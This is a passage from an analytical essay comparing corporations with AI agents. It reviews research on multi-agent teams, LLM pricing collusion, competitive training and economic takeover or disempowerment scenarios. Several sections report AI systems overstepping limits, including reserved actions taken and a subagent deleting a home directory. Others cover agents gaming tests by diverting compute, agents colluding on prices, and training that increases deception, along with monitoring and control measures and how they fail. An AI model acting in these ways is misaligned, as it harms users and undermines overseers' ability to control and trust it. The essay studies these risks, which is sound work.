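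All of those teams ran on Claude. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, and studied limits that the user had written down. In each of 600 office tasks, the user asked for some preparation but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while also having access to a tool for faxing it. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, networks of equal agents in 0.7 per cent, and hierarchies, where supervisors passed work down to other agents, in 11.7 per cent. Hierarchies also finished the requested work in 97 per cent of tasks, compared with about 86 per cent for the other arrangements.

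Adding levels of supervisors made teams overstep more often, from 2.7 per cent of tasks with one level to 19.8 per cent with three. But more than seven in ten of the lost limits were dropped at the first handoff, when the lead agent rephrased the user's request. The extra levels mostly gave agents more chances to act on an instruction that had already lost its limits.

The scruples of the worker at the end of the chain still mattered a great deal. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a hierarchy, the team overstepped in only 1 per cent of tasks, although Sol often dropped the user's limits when it passed work on. A careful worker can therefore hold back even when nobody has told it the limits. When Sol supervised workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the team overstepped in 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with about 9 per cent when every agent ran on Nano. Xu and colleagues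 also describe a real case from July 2026, in which a user asked a coding agent running on Sol to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

Delegation can weaken or strengthen a model's restraint. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that it made models from four of six developers more likely to carry out harmful requests, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to.

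Agents can also lose their restraint without any division of work. In Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), two or three copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. All six models, which are now old, judged such acts more acceptable after a group discussion than when they answered alone. Human groups shift in the same direction. Whether the shift counts as losing a scruple depends on one's ethics, because a utilitarian might say the discussion improved the models' judgment.

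Bad influences have a less debatable effect. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks under different supervisors, colleagues and memories of past work. Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5 per cent of cases when none of these influences was bad and in 60.1 per cent when two were. The figure was 50.3 per cent when all three were bad, so the effects don't add up. But the bad supervisors and colleagues were pressing the agent to misbehave, whereas the teams that Shen and colleagues studied lost their restraint even when nobody in them was trying to undermine it.

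### A goal that somebody else supplied

These results are good evidence for only one part of the case against corporations, that dividing work can remove a restraint every member would have shown alone. They don't show that a team develops an unbounded objective, because a person supplied the goal in each business task, and the goals had limits. The bank asked for 25 per cent more profit and the team promised 28 per cent, which is ambitious but still bounded.

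The sepsis task shows how easily one can mistake lost restraint for maximizing. In the version that Srinivasan and colleagues used, the program decides on 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so if the program treats *n* patients, the average cost is

*$500 + $35 × n*

The researchers asked for an average cost of at most $1,000, which allows 14 treatments. They also asked the agents to catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases, which takes at least 27 treatments and an average cost of $1,445. No program can do both, since even one that treated only sick patients would miss 14 of the 28 if it stayed within the budget.

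The Mythos Preview teams did far worse than that. Their average can't have been more than about 16 per cent of sepsis cases, or four or five patients, because a later change in how the team worked raised it by 84 points. The transcripts show that these teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data. This as-if maximization was unusually careless, although from outside, a program that sends nearly all its sepsis patients home looks like a deliberate attempt to cut costs without limit, well past the $1,000 the researchers had asked for. An agent that had really tried to balance money against lives would have saved more patients on the same budget.

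To find out whether a team of agents can acquire an unbounded objective, researchers could give it the same test as a bank's managers. They would let the team meet its annual lending target in October, with money and borrowers to spare. If the agents kept lending without being asked, that would be much closer to what the essayists fear. Agents that compete for customers might have more reason to keep lending than a team that works alone.

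### Giving someone responsibility for the whole

If scruples get lost because nobody is responsible for the whole, giving somebody that responsibility should bring them back. Srinivasan and colleagues tried this by making one of the eight coders a safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change anyone's code. They also had the project manager write down the safety requirements and share them with every coder. Together these measures produced the 84-point improvement in the Mythos Preview teams, which then caught more sepsis cases than an ordinary single agent. The measures worked for most of the other models too, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind a single agent on the news task.

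The safety lead made agents more likely to test the program and repair it. The document had almost no effect on testing, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own part. In the consulting tasks, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command with authority over the team raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above those of a single agent.

Other common management measures were much less reliable. Having coders review each other's work didn't close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal on the sepsis task but didn't help Opus 4.6. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't reliable either, perhaps because each could assume that another coder would handle it.

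Agents can also obey a rule without achieving its purpose. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that do one another favours that bypass procedures meant to control changes. When the researchers told agents to send such requests only to an administrator, the agents complied. But the agents in charge of the resources saw the requests in a shared channel and granted them anyway, and the rate of harm stayed about the same, at 44.7 per cent.

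Xu and colleagues had more success with a check outside the team. Before an agent used any tool, a separate program compared the action with the user's original request, not the version passed down through the supervisors. Unauthorized actions became less common in every set of models they tested, and the share of tasks completed changed by at most 4.5 points. They also tried attaching the user's limits to each handoff and letting supervisors tighten but not loosen them. This stopped unauthorized actions completely, but supervisors tightened the limits so much that, in the worst case, the system blocked more than half of the actions the user had asked for.

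## What the analogy predicts when AI agents compete

A team of AI agents working alone can stop when it meets its target, but a company with competitors may lose customers if it stops, even if AI makes all its decisions. If markets already push firms towards goals that nobody in them chose, markets full of AI agents should do the same, and probably faster. Researchers have written detailed scenarios of how this could happen and have begun to test parts of them in simulated markets.

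### Growth that nobody wants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes an economy that destroys humanity even though nobody in it intends to. His story starts with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, so some companies automate management, and the rest fall behind.

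Automated companies negotiate faster than others, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities join with robotic manufacturers until the group can supply everything it needs. Critch calls this network the *production web*. One member develops engineering software that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

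At first people are delighted, because goods have never been so cheap. But banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring, because competition law depends on whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the web of companies for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

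Critch then varies the scenario, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. He calls what happens in these scenarios a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who walks in front, and if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

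In Land's account, capital also gets around obstacles, but Critch declines to treat his process as an agent. His argument requires only competitive pressure to produce, which favours faster methods over slower ones, including those that rely on humans. If he is right, shutting down one company achieves little, because others will do the same work. He therefore wants AI systems that strongly prefer human survival, and agreements or rules that reduce the pressure on all companies at once.

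### A company that still serves its shareholders

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story is missing a step. Critch writes that each company is loosely "maximizing production", but Christiano asked why it would do that if the AI systems running it were aligned with its shareholders. Competition rewards companies for producing, but it doesn't require them to value production for its own sake. An aligned company would automate, trade and reinvest as fast as any other, then spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders asked for, presumably including breathable air.

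Spending on people could still slow a company down, and selection might then favour companies that spend nothing on them. Christiano thinks this effect is far too slow to matter. Suppose owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, and one owner reinvests only 95 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the owner's share falls by only about 31 per cent. Either way, the owner ends up at least 5,000 times richer than at the start.

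Critch answered that boards would give up control a little at a time. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them, perhaps after it has warned them of the risk. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they have no agreement to do so. Each decision satisfies the board, given what its rivals are doing, but the company still drifts away from what the board members care about.

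Christiano considers an AI misaligned if it keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting from what they really want. If shareholders can no longer get their own resources back, he thinks the AI has failed them and the best remedy is to align it better. Critch expects companies to work on alignment anyway, so he would rather have new researchers study how competitors can reach agreements.

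Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about what happens when alignment is good but imperfect. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small failures add up. An AI that does what its owner wants 99.99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 decisions without a lapse. Christiano thinks an AI that was really trying to help would tell the board about the problem, so the board could correct it.

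Much therefore depends on how easily a board can check the AI's decisions. Suppose an automated bank makes 1,000 loans a day and its directors can review ten. If the AI shows them the ten most worrying loans, that may be enough. If it hides those, the directors are checking 1 per cent of the loans with little to guide their choice. The outside check that Xu and colleagues placed on their agents worked well, but it enforced written limits, and a board also has wishes that nobody has written down.

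Christiano's aligned company also has a clearer purpose than many real ones. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that companies aim at a high share price, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. For example, a shareholder in a chemical company may live downstream from its factory and be harmed by its pollution.

Others doubted that governments would stand by, because a few countries control much of the world economy and regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them of the danger, they would have strong reason to agree on limits. Critch nevertheless estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system. These were personal estimates from 2021, and he said both had fallen over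 the previous three years.

### Training models to win customers

Competition could also weaken the AI's own restraint, because companies may train their models on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its name from Scott Alexander's essay on competition.

In the sales task, a model read the description of a real product on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. Another AI model played twenty customers with different personalities, each of whom chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning pitch. In a variation called *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what the customers would say about both pitches. They repeated the procedure with statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024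 cases for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou told the models to be truthful and had a third model check the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

The table gives results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of contests against it.

| Model and task | Contests won (%) | Problem | Before training (% of messages) | After training (% of messages) |
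|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama, elections | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama, social media | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll in a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training didn't just exploit quirks of the simulated customers.

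Most of the effects El and Zou found are smaller than their paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. However, El and Zou made only one pass through the training data, and a company might keep training its model this way for years.

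Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, so some of the dishonesty may come from the training itself rather than from any advantage in lying. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate the two causes. The best evidence for a race to the bottom is Qwen's social media posts, which won the most contests while their rate of disinformation nearly tripled. In the same contest, Llama's posts also won more often, but with less disinformation than before. This is a small example of the competition Kuipers hoped for, which rewards better behaviour.

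### High prices without an agreement

AI agents may also harm customers by competing too little. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulates a market with two firms whose products are similar but not identical. If each product costs $1 to supply, the paper's demand formula implies that competing firms will charge about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.93, sell 23 per cent less and make about 50 per cent more profit. Two separate firms could together earn the same profit by both charging $1.93, but each could then earn more by undercutting the other.

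A separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's prices. In each of 300 rounds, both agents chose a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. Each agent could write notes to itself for later rounds but couldn't communicate with the other. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and didn't suggest cooperating with the other firm or reveal that a computer was setting that firm's prices.

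In 21 runs with instructions that repeated the importance of profit, the agents earned close to what a monopolist would. In another 21 runs, the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents' answers to direct questions showed that they already had this information, so a harmless-looking change of emphasis was enough to change what customers paid. Fish and colleagues got similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

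The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. To test this, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which gave the rival a reason not to cut prices. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

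*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of cooperation broke down quite easily. The experiments used the open model DeepSeek-R1, with some agents made patient (told to maximize profit over a long period) and others short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (%) |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0 |
| Two patient | 22 |
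| One patient, one short-sighted | 10 |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7 |
| Two patient, one on a larger model | 21 |
| Three patient | 36 |
| Four patient | 11 |
| Five patient | 3 |

Pairing a language model with an older kind of pricing algorithm also kept prices near the competitive level. A difference in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues had found that high prices survived when firms used different pricing agents, so the protection customers get from variety probably depends on which agents are in the market. Keppo and colleagues also cite Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms in real markets raised profit margins only when all local competitors used them.

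These results are nearly the opposite of Critch's story, in which competition forces companies to produce more and more. The pricing agents sell less than they would under competition. This weakens the idea that AI agents in a market must always push production up, but it doesn't make them any safer for customers. People also gave these agents their profit goal, though nobody asked them to set high prices.

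### Services that never become one agent

Eric Drexler expects AI to be able to do all the work of an economy without forming a single agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might design a bridge and another test the design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving and eventually do any job, even if no system in it had a long-term goal.

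Drexler argues that a collection of AI systems need not behave like one rational agent, even if every system in it is rational. There is no standard way to combine the goals of many agents into one, and agents who each act sensibly can all end up worse off, like the farmers who switch off their filters. He also thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding, for example by giving them different designs and information and having them check one another's work.

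In a 2023 update, he wrote that large language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated, but that his general picture of how AI would develop and be organized still fit quite well. One language model can write a contract, test a bridge design and price a loan, so it is much less specialized than the services he had described. But a company can still give each copy a bounded role.

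Critics often argue that companies won't keep AI within such limits. Arguing against earlier proposals of this kind in 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen said that AI tools which wait for human decisions will lose out to agents that act for themselves, because agents are faster and can learn from what they do. The boards in Critch's scenario cancel their meetings for much the same reason. The job of running a whole company also has no clear end point. If an AI has that job and aims for ever more profit, the bounded services under it are in the same position as the underwriter and the marketer at the bank.

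The pricing experiments support Drexler on one point, because the two agents controlled only prices and shared no procedure for making decisions, so they were not a group agent by Pettit's test. But customers still paid more, so keeping AI services from merging into one agent doesn't prevent them from doing harm together. Drexler's advice to use different systems did fairly well in Keppo and colleagues' tests, except when large and small models were paired.

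### Prices that keep AI agents at work

Competition might even restrain AI agents that have goals of their own. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026). Each firm in his model owns some computing power and lets an AI agent divide it between useful work and a task the owner doesn't want, such as gaming a test without solving the problem. The agent tries to maximize

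*m × profit + test score*

where *m* is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The agent goes on diverting computing power until a little more would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score.

If agents throughout the economy divert more computing power from useful work, firms have less AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. With cheaper labour and scarcer AI, each remaining unit of useful AI earns more profit. This gives an agent that values profit a stronger reason to return computing power to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline. It operates through lower wages, so workers bear part of the cost.

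The discipline weakens if diversion makes a disaster more likely, for instance when agents interfere with systems that many firms share. A disaster would destroy profits but would not change the test score. As the risk rises, *m* falls and profit counts for less in the agent's choice, so the agent diverts more, which raises the risk further.

In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the economy can settle at very different levels of diversion under the same conditions, depending on what agents expect. If they expect little diversion, they divert about 3 per cent of computing power, and the chance of a disaster is about 14 per cent. If they expect a lot, they divert about 87 per cent, and disaster is almost certain. A third outcome, at 35 per cent, is unstable because a small change in expectations would push the economy away from it. The example assumes a disaster that destroys 99 per cent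 of output, so Pinter chose the numbers to show that such a trap is possible, not to estimate how likely it is.

To get more realistic numbers, he asked four AI models to estimate the conditions among 10,000 software firms. Under their twelve central estimates, agents would divert between 1 and 7 per cent of computing power, the yearly chance of disaster would be at most 1.3 per cent, and there would be no high-diversion trap. These results are reassuring only if the estimates are good, and the models largely assumed low diversion. In two of their more pessimistic scenarios, the chances of disaster were about 68 and 83 per cent.

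Price discipline works only on agents that value their firm's profit. An agent that cared only about its test score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Price discipline also wouldn't stop Critch's production web, where the trouble comes from companies that are very good at producing.

Pinter considers what happens if one AI provider controls the agents at many firms. The provider would know that diverting computing power lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes diversion less costly, but also that a disaster could hit all of them, which makes it more costly. Either effect can be stronger. He finds a better case for shifting some spending from computing power to checking what agents do. In his one-sector model, a small shift by all firms together makes people better off.

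### Rivals that take less

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, starts from much worse assumptions in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). His AI is far stronger than any government and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. Thompson argues that it may still have good reasons not to take everything.

Suppose several such AIs control different regions and people can move part of their production between them. An AI can steal 100 tons of zinc this year, but people will then move production elsewhere, and it will get only 20 tons in each later year. Or it can take 60 tons every year without driving production away. Taking 60 gives up 40 tons now and gains 40 in every later year. By Thompson's formula, the AI prefers to take less if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

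Even if people have nowhere to go, a patient AI would rather keep taxing them than ruin them. If the AI has only one chance to steal, people can refuse to produce more than they need until it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires the AI to be short-sighted and people to be unable to punish it or escape from it. He therefore warns against a proposal to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals, because a powerful AI with no interest in the future would have less reason to leave people anything.

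Escaping the worst outcome is a low standard, since the AI in the first two cases still takes most of what people produce or taxes them without their consent. The argument also assumes that people remain worth keeping. Thompson answers that even an AI better than people at everything has better uses for its time than mining zinc. But people need land, food and energy to mine. If machines could produce ten tons on the land that feeds miners who produce one, a patient AI would have a reason to take the land. Critch's story ends similarly, with machines using up what people need to live.

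Rivalry also fails to protect people in Thompson's world if the AIs agree to take the same amount, as he acknowledges, because people then gain nothing by fleeing. He relies on patience to make an AI take less, but patience can also help rivals cooperate. Keppo and colleagues' patient sellers cooperated when there were two or three of them but not when there were five, so people in Thompson's world might do best with many patient AIs to choose from.

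## What changes when employees are replaced by AI agents

As long as Thompson's AI needed people to mine zinc, it had a reason to leave them some of it. Companies and governments have also needed people, as workers, customers and taxpayers, and comparisons between corporations and AI tend to take that need for granted. A bank that replaces its staff with AI agents no longer needs those people, and it also loses their doubts, fear of prison and need for sleep. Some of these changes make the bank more like an unbounded optimizer, and others less.

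### Being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize it. In its account, people keep large institutions working for them partly through deliberate action, as when voters remove governments, customers boycott companies, and workers strike or find a better employer. But institutions also serve people simply because they run on human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if its ministers don't care about them. Past systems that failed to meet basic human needs tended to collapse.

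AI could weaken the limits that come from depending on human workers. Workers can't shut down a bank by striking if it has no staff, and a government that taxes AI companies has less need for healthy workers. AI agents are cheap to copy and don't get tired, so competing firms have good reason to switch to them. Where a firm already profits from harming people, the agents may do so more effectively than employees did. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of human influence in one area to cause losses in others, because economic power buys political influence and shapes culture, and cultural change affects what people buy and how they vote.

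*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue instead of its citizens' work. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about at least Saudi Arabia, where the government has spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But Saudis can't vote out their rulers, so the example supports the weaker claim that a state can ignore its citizens' opinions more easily if it doesn't need their work. The paper proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reason to look after people.

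According to this argument, replacing a bank's employees with AI agents leaves its goal unchanged but removes some of the forces that restrained the bank when that goal diverged from people's needs.

Davidson (2025), in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that people will still own the capital. Suppose a town earns £100 million a year, of which £60 million is wages and £40 million is profit and rent. AI then replaces every worker and doubles output. Nobody earns a wage, but the whole £200 million goes to people who own shares and land. People as a group are richer, though an underwriter who lost her job may have nothing. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people, rather than humans losing it altogether.

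He also asks how the heads of a few governments and AI companies could all lose control if their AI were aligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite good alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a passenger decides where a taxi goes without steering it.

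However, owning capital is a weaker protection once people have nothing else. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension can't. People can also keep formal power but lose real control. British tax officials still work in the king's name, although he has no say in how the government spends the money. Ministers could likewise end up signing whatever an AI system had prepared. But Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688, so the way English kings lost their power is at least as much evidence for open conflict as for gradual decline.

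Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of conflict. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it down, and they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But workers have the most power to resist while firms still need them, so a movement that waits for obvious harm may start too late.

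*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a different problem with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which relies on today's institutions being aligned enough to correct their own mistakes. If the institutions aren't, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues think, but are also less able to prevent the loss.

Davidson tries to construct the best version of the argument himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose systems don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. Anyone who wants to compete has to use these systems, even though they give their owner less than 1 per cent of the value and divert the rest to their own ends. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad. Davidson finds the story coherent but unlikely.

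In the outcome he considers more likely, an AI-run bank would carry out its owners' wishes more exactly than human staff ever did. It would then go on lending without limit unless the owners decided they had enough.

### What employees hold back

An employer who wants something terrible done has to find people willing to do it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI systems can leave room for human disobedience. An arms race rewards speed, which pushes people out of decisions, but the paper argues that countries may be safer if even their enemies keep people in charge.

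When a bank employee refuses a request, the work usually gets done anyway, because the manager asks someone else. If each clerk has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to falsify records, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of twenty clerks will agree. But by the time the manager finds that clerk, he has probably told several others what he is planning, and any of them could report him. If an AI agent refuses nine times out of ten, he can get the same odds by wording the request in twenty different ways, provided the attempts are independent. He can also give each attempt to a fresh copy that doesn't remember the earlier ones.

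Employees can also tell outsiders what a company is doing. In 2021 Frances Haugen, who had worked at Facebook, gave regulators and journalists thousands of pages of internal documents. An AI agent may read far more of a firm's files than she did, but few employers would let it contact a regulator on its own, since it might misunderstand a document or be fooled by a forged one. Shen and colleagues found that even inside a team, other agents may stop emailing an agent that objects.

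Fear of prison can also protect customers, since even a director who cares only about himself may turn down an illegal scheme that would take their money. An AI agent has no freedom to lose. If agents do all the work below the board, prosecutors have fewer people to charge, and the directors can say they didn't know what the agents were doing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through corporations that courts can hold liable. The paper answers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment by arguing that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, and that people will still be able to vote, tax and regulate. This assumes that votes will still influence the state when it no longer depends on voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

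Fatigue limits how much work an employee can do. A clerk who works 40 hours a week makes no collections calls during the other 128, while an AI agent can work all 168. Replacing tired people, who make careless mistakes, would leave some borrowers better off, but a bank with an unbounded lending target could then pursue that target at night and on Sundays.

Employees also have a stake in human survival. Yudkowsky doubted that a tobacco firm's staff would go along with a plan that killed them, and in Critch's production web scenario, machines use up drinking water and oxygen only after they have replaced nearly all the staff. Owners and directors have the same stake, but replacing employees cuts the number of people whose interest in surviving also protects everyone else from thousands to perhaps a dozen directors and some shareholders, few of whom see the daily work.

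These limits may disappear unevenly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. One underwriter with AI assistants might do the work of five. Her refusal to take part in a scheme would then matter more, because the bank would lose five people's work instead of one's. But if she agreed, there would be four fewer colleagues to object.

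### Workers that improve their successors

AI can speed up employees' work, while hiring can't make them think faster. The best measurement of this speedup comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's research and development (R&D). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, staffing, computing power and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

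METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

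The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than messier work.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' work. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose computing power used to contribute 40 per cent of progress and better methods 60 per cent. If the contribution from computing power stays at 40, better methods have to contribute 160 to bring the total from 100 to 200, so researchers must improve them about 2.7 times as fast.

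Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to

*√(labour × computing power for experiments)*

To make discoveries 2.7 times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs 2.7², or about seven, times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at this pace, so Cotra raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Such self-reports are weak evidence and her model is rough, but the two figures are strikingly close.

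Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, no matter how many. If she is right, replacing human work with AI removes one of the main differences between companies and the fast, unified AI that Yudkowsky feared.

AI workers can also help make better AI workers. A bank can send its underwriters on a course, but better underwriters don't make the next course much better. At an AI company, a better model can speed up research on its successor, which the company can then use for every job at once. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this acceleration from increasing over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks,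 so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that during 2027 a company will probably be better off with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

This feedback increases a company's capabilities without changing its goals. A laboratory that doubles its pace can still stop, as Amodei's decision to delay a training run showed, but people have less time to decide. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers go faster.

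### One set of errors

A bank that uses many copies of one model also copies its mistakes. Suppose three human reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a forged set of accounts. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If three copies of one model have the same 10 per cent chance but always miss the same forgeries, all three miss it one time in ten, just as a single copy would.

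Shared errors also make very large losses more likely. If 1,000 underwriters each assess one loan of a new kind, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging it, the bank makes about ten mistakes. If all 1,000 are copies that make the same judgment, the bank usually makes none, but one time in a hundred it gets every loan wrong. The average is ten mistakes in both cases, but a bank that can easily survive ten bad loans may not survive a thousand.

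Replacing a bank's employees with copies of one AI model makes the bank more unified but no more ambitious. The copies come much closer to sharing one purpose than a human sales team and finance department do, though copies with different roles can still work at cross purposes, as the agents building the news recommender did.

Shared traits can also be good. If a model reliably refuses to lend to people who can't repay, every copy of it should refuse, so a manager can't get the loan approved by switching to another copy.

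### Where an AI agent may be the safer employee

AI developers can try to build such refusals into a model before it starts work. Anthropic relies on *Claude's constitution* to train its models and treats it as the final authority on how they should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who won't break antitrust law. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

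AI agents could be more restrained than the people they replace, because a developer can train a model to follow ethical rules, whereas a bank can't give a new clerk a conscience. But Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document that sets out its rules. The developer can also rewrite the rules, and a bank that finds one model too scrupulous can switch to another. A trained rule is therefore a strong limit on the bank only if all the models it could use have the same rule.

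AI agents can also leave more complete records than employees do. Two bankers can agree on something in a lift without leaving a record, but a bank can store every message its agents exchange and every action they take. Somebody still has to read the records. If 1,000 agents each produce 50 pages a day and a person can read 200, the bank needs 250 readers, so it will probably use AI to read them too. If the AI readers are copies of the agents they check, they may miss the same problems the agents missed.

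Outsiders can also use records only if the company shares them. METR could interview Anthropic's employees, who may remember something that the company has deleted or never wrote down. If the researchers were AIs, an investigator would depend more on what the company had kept.

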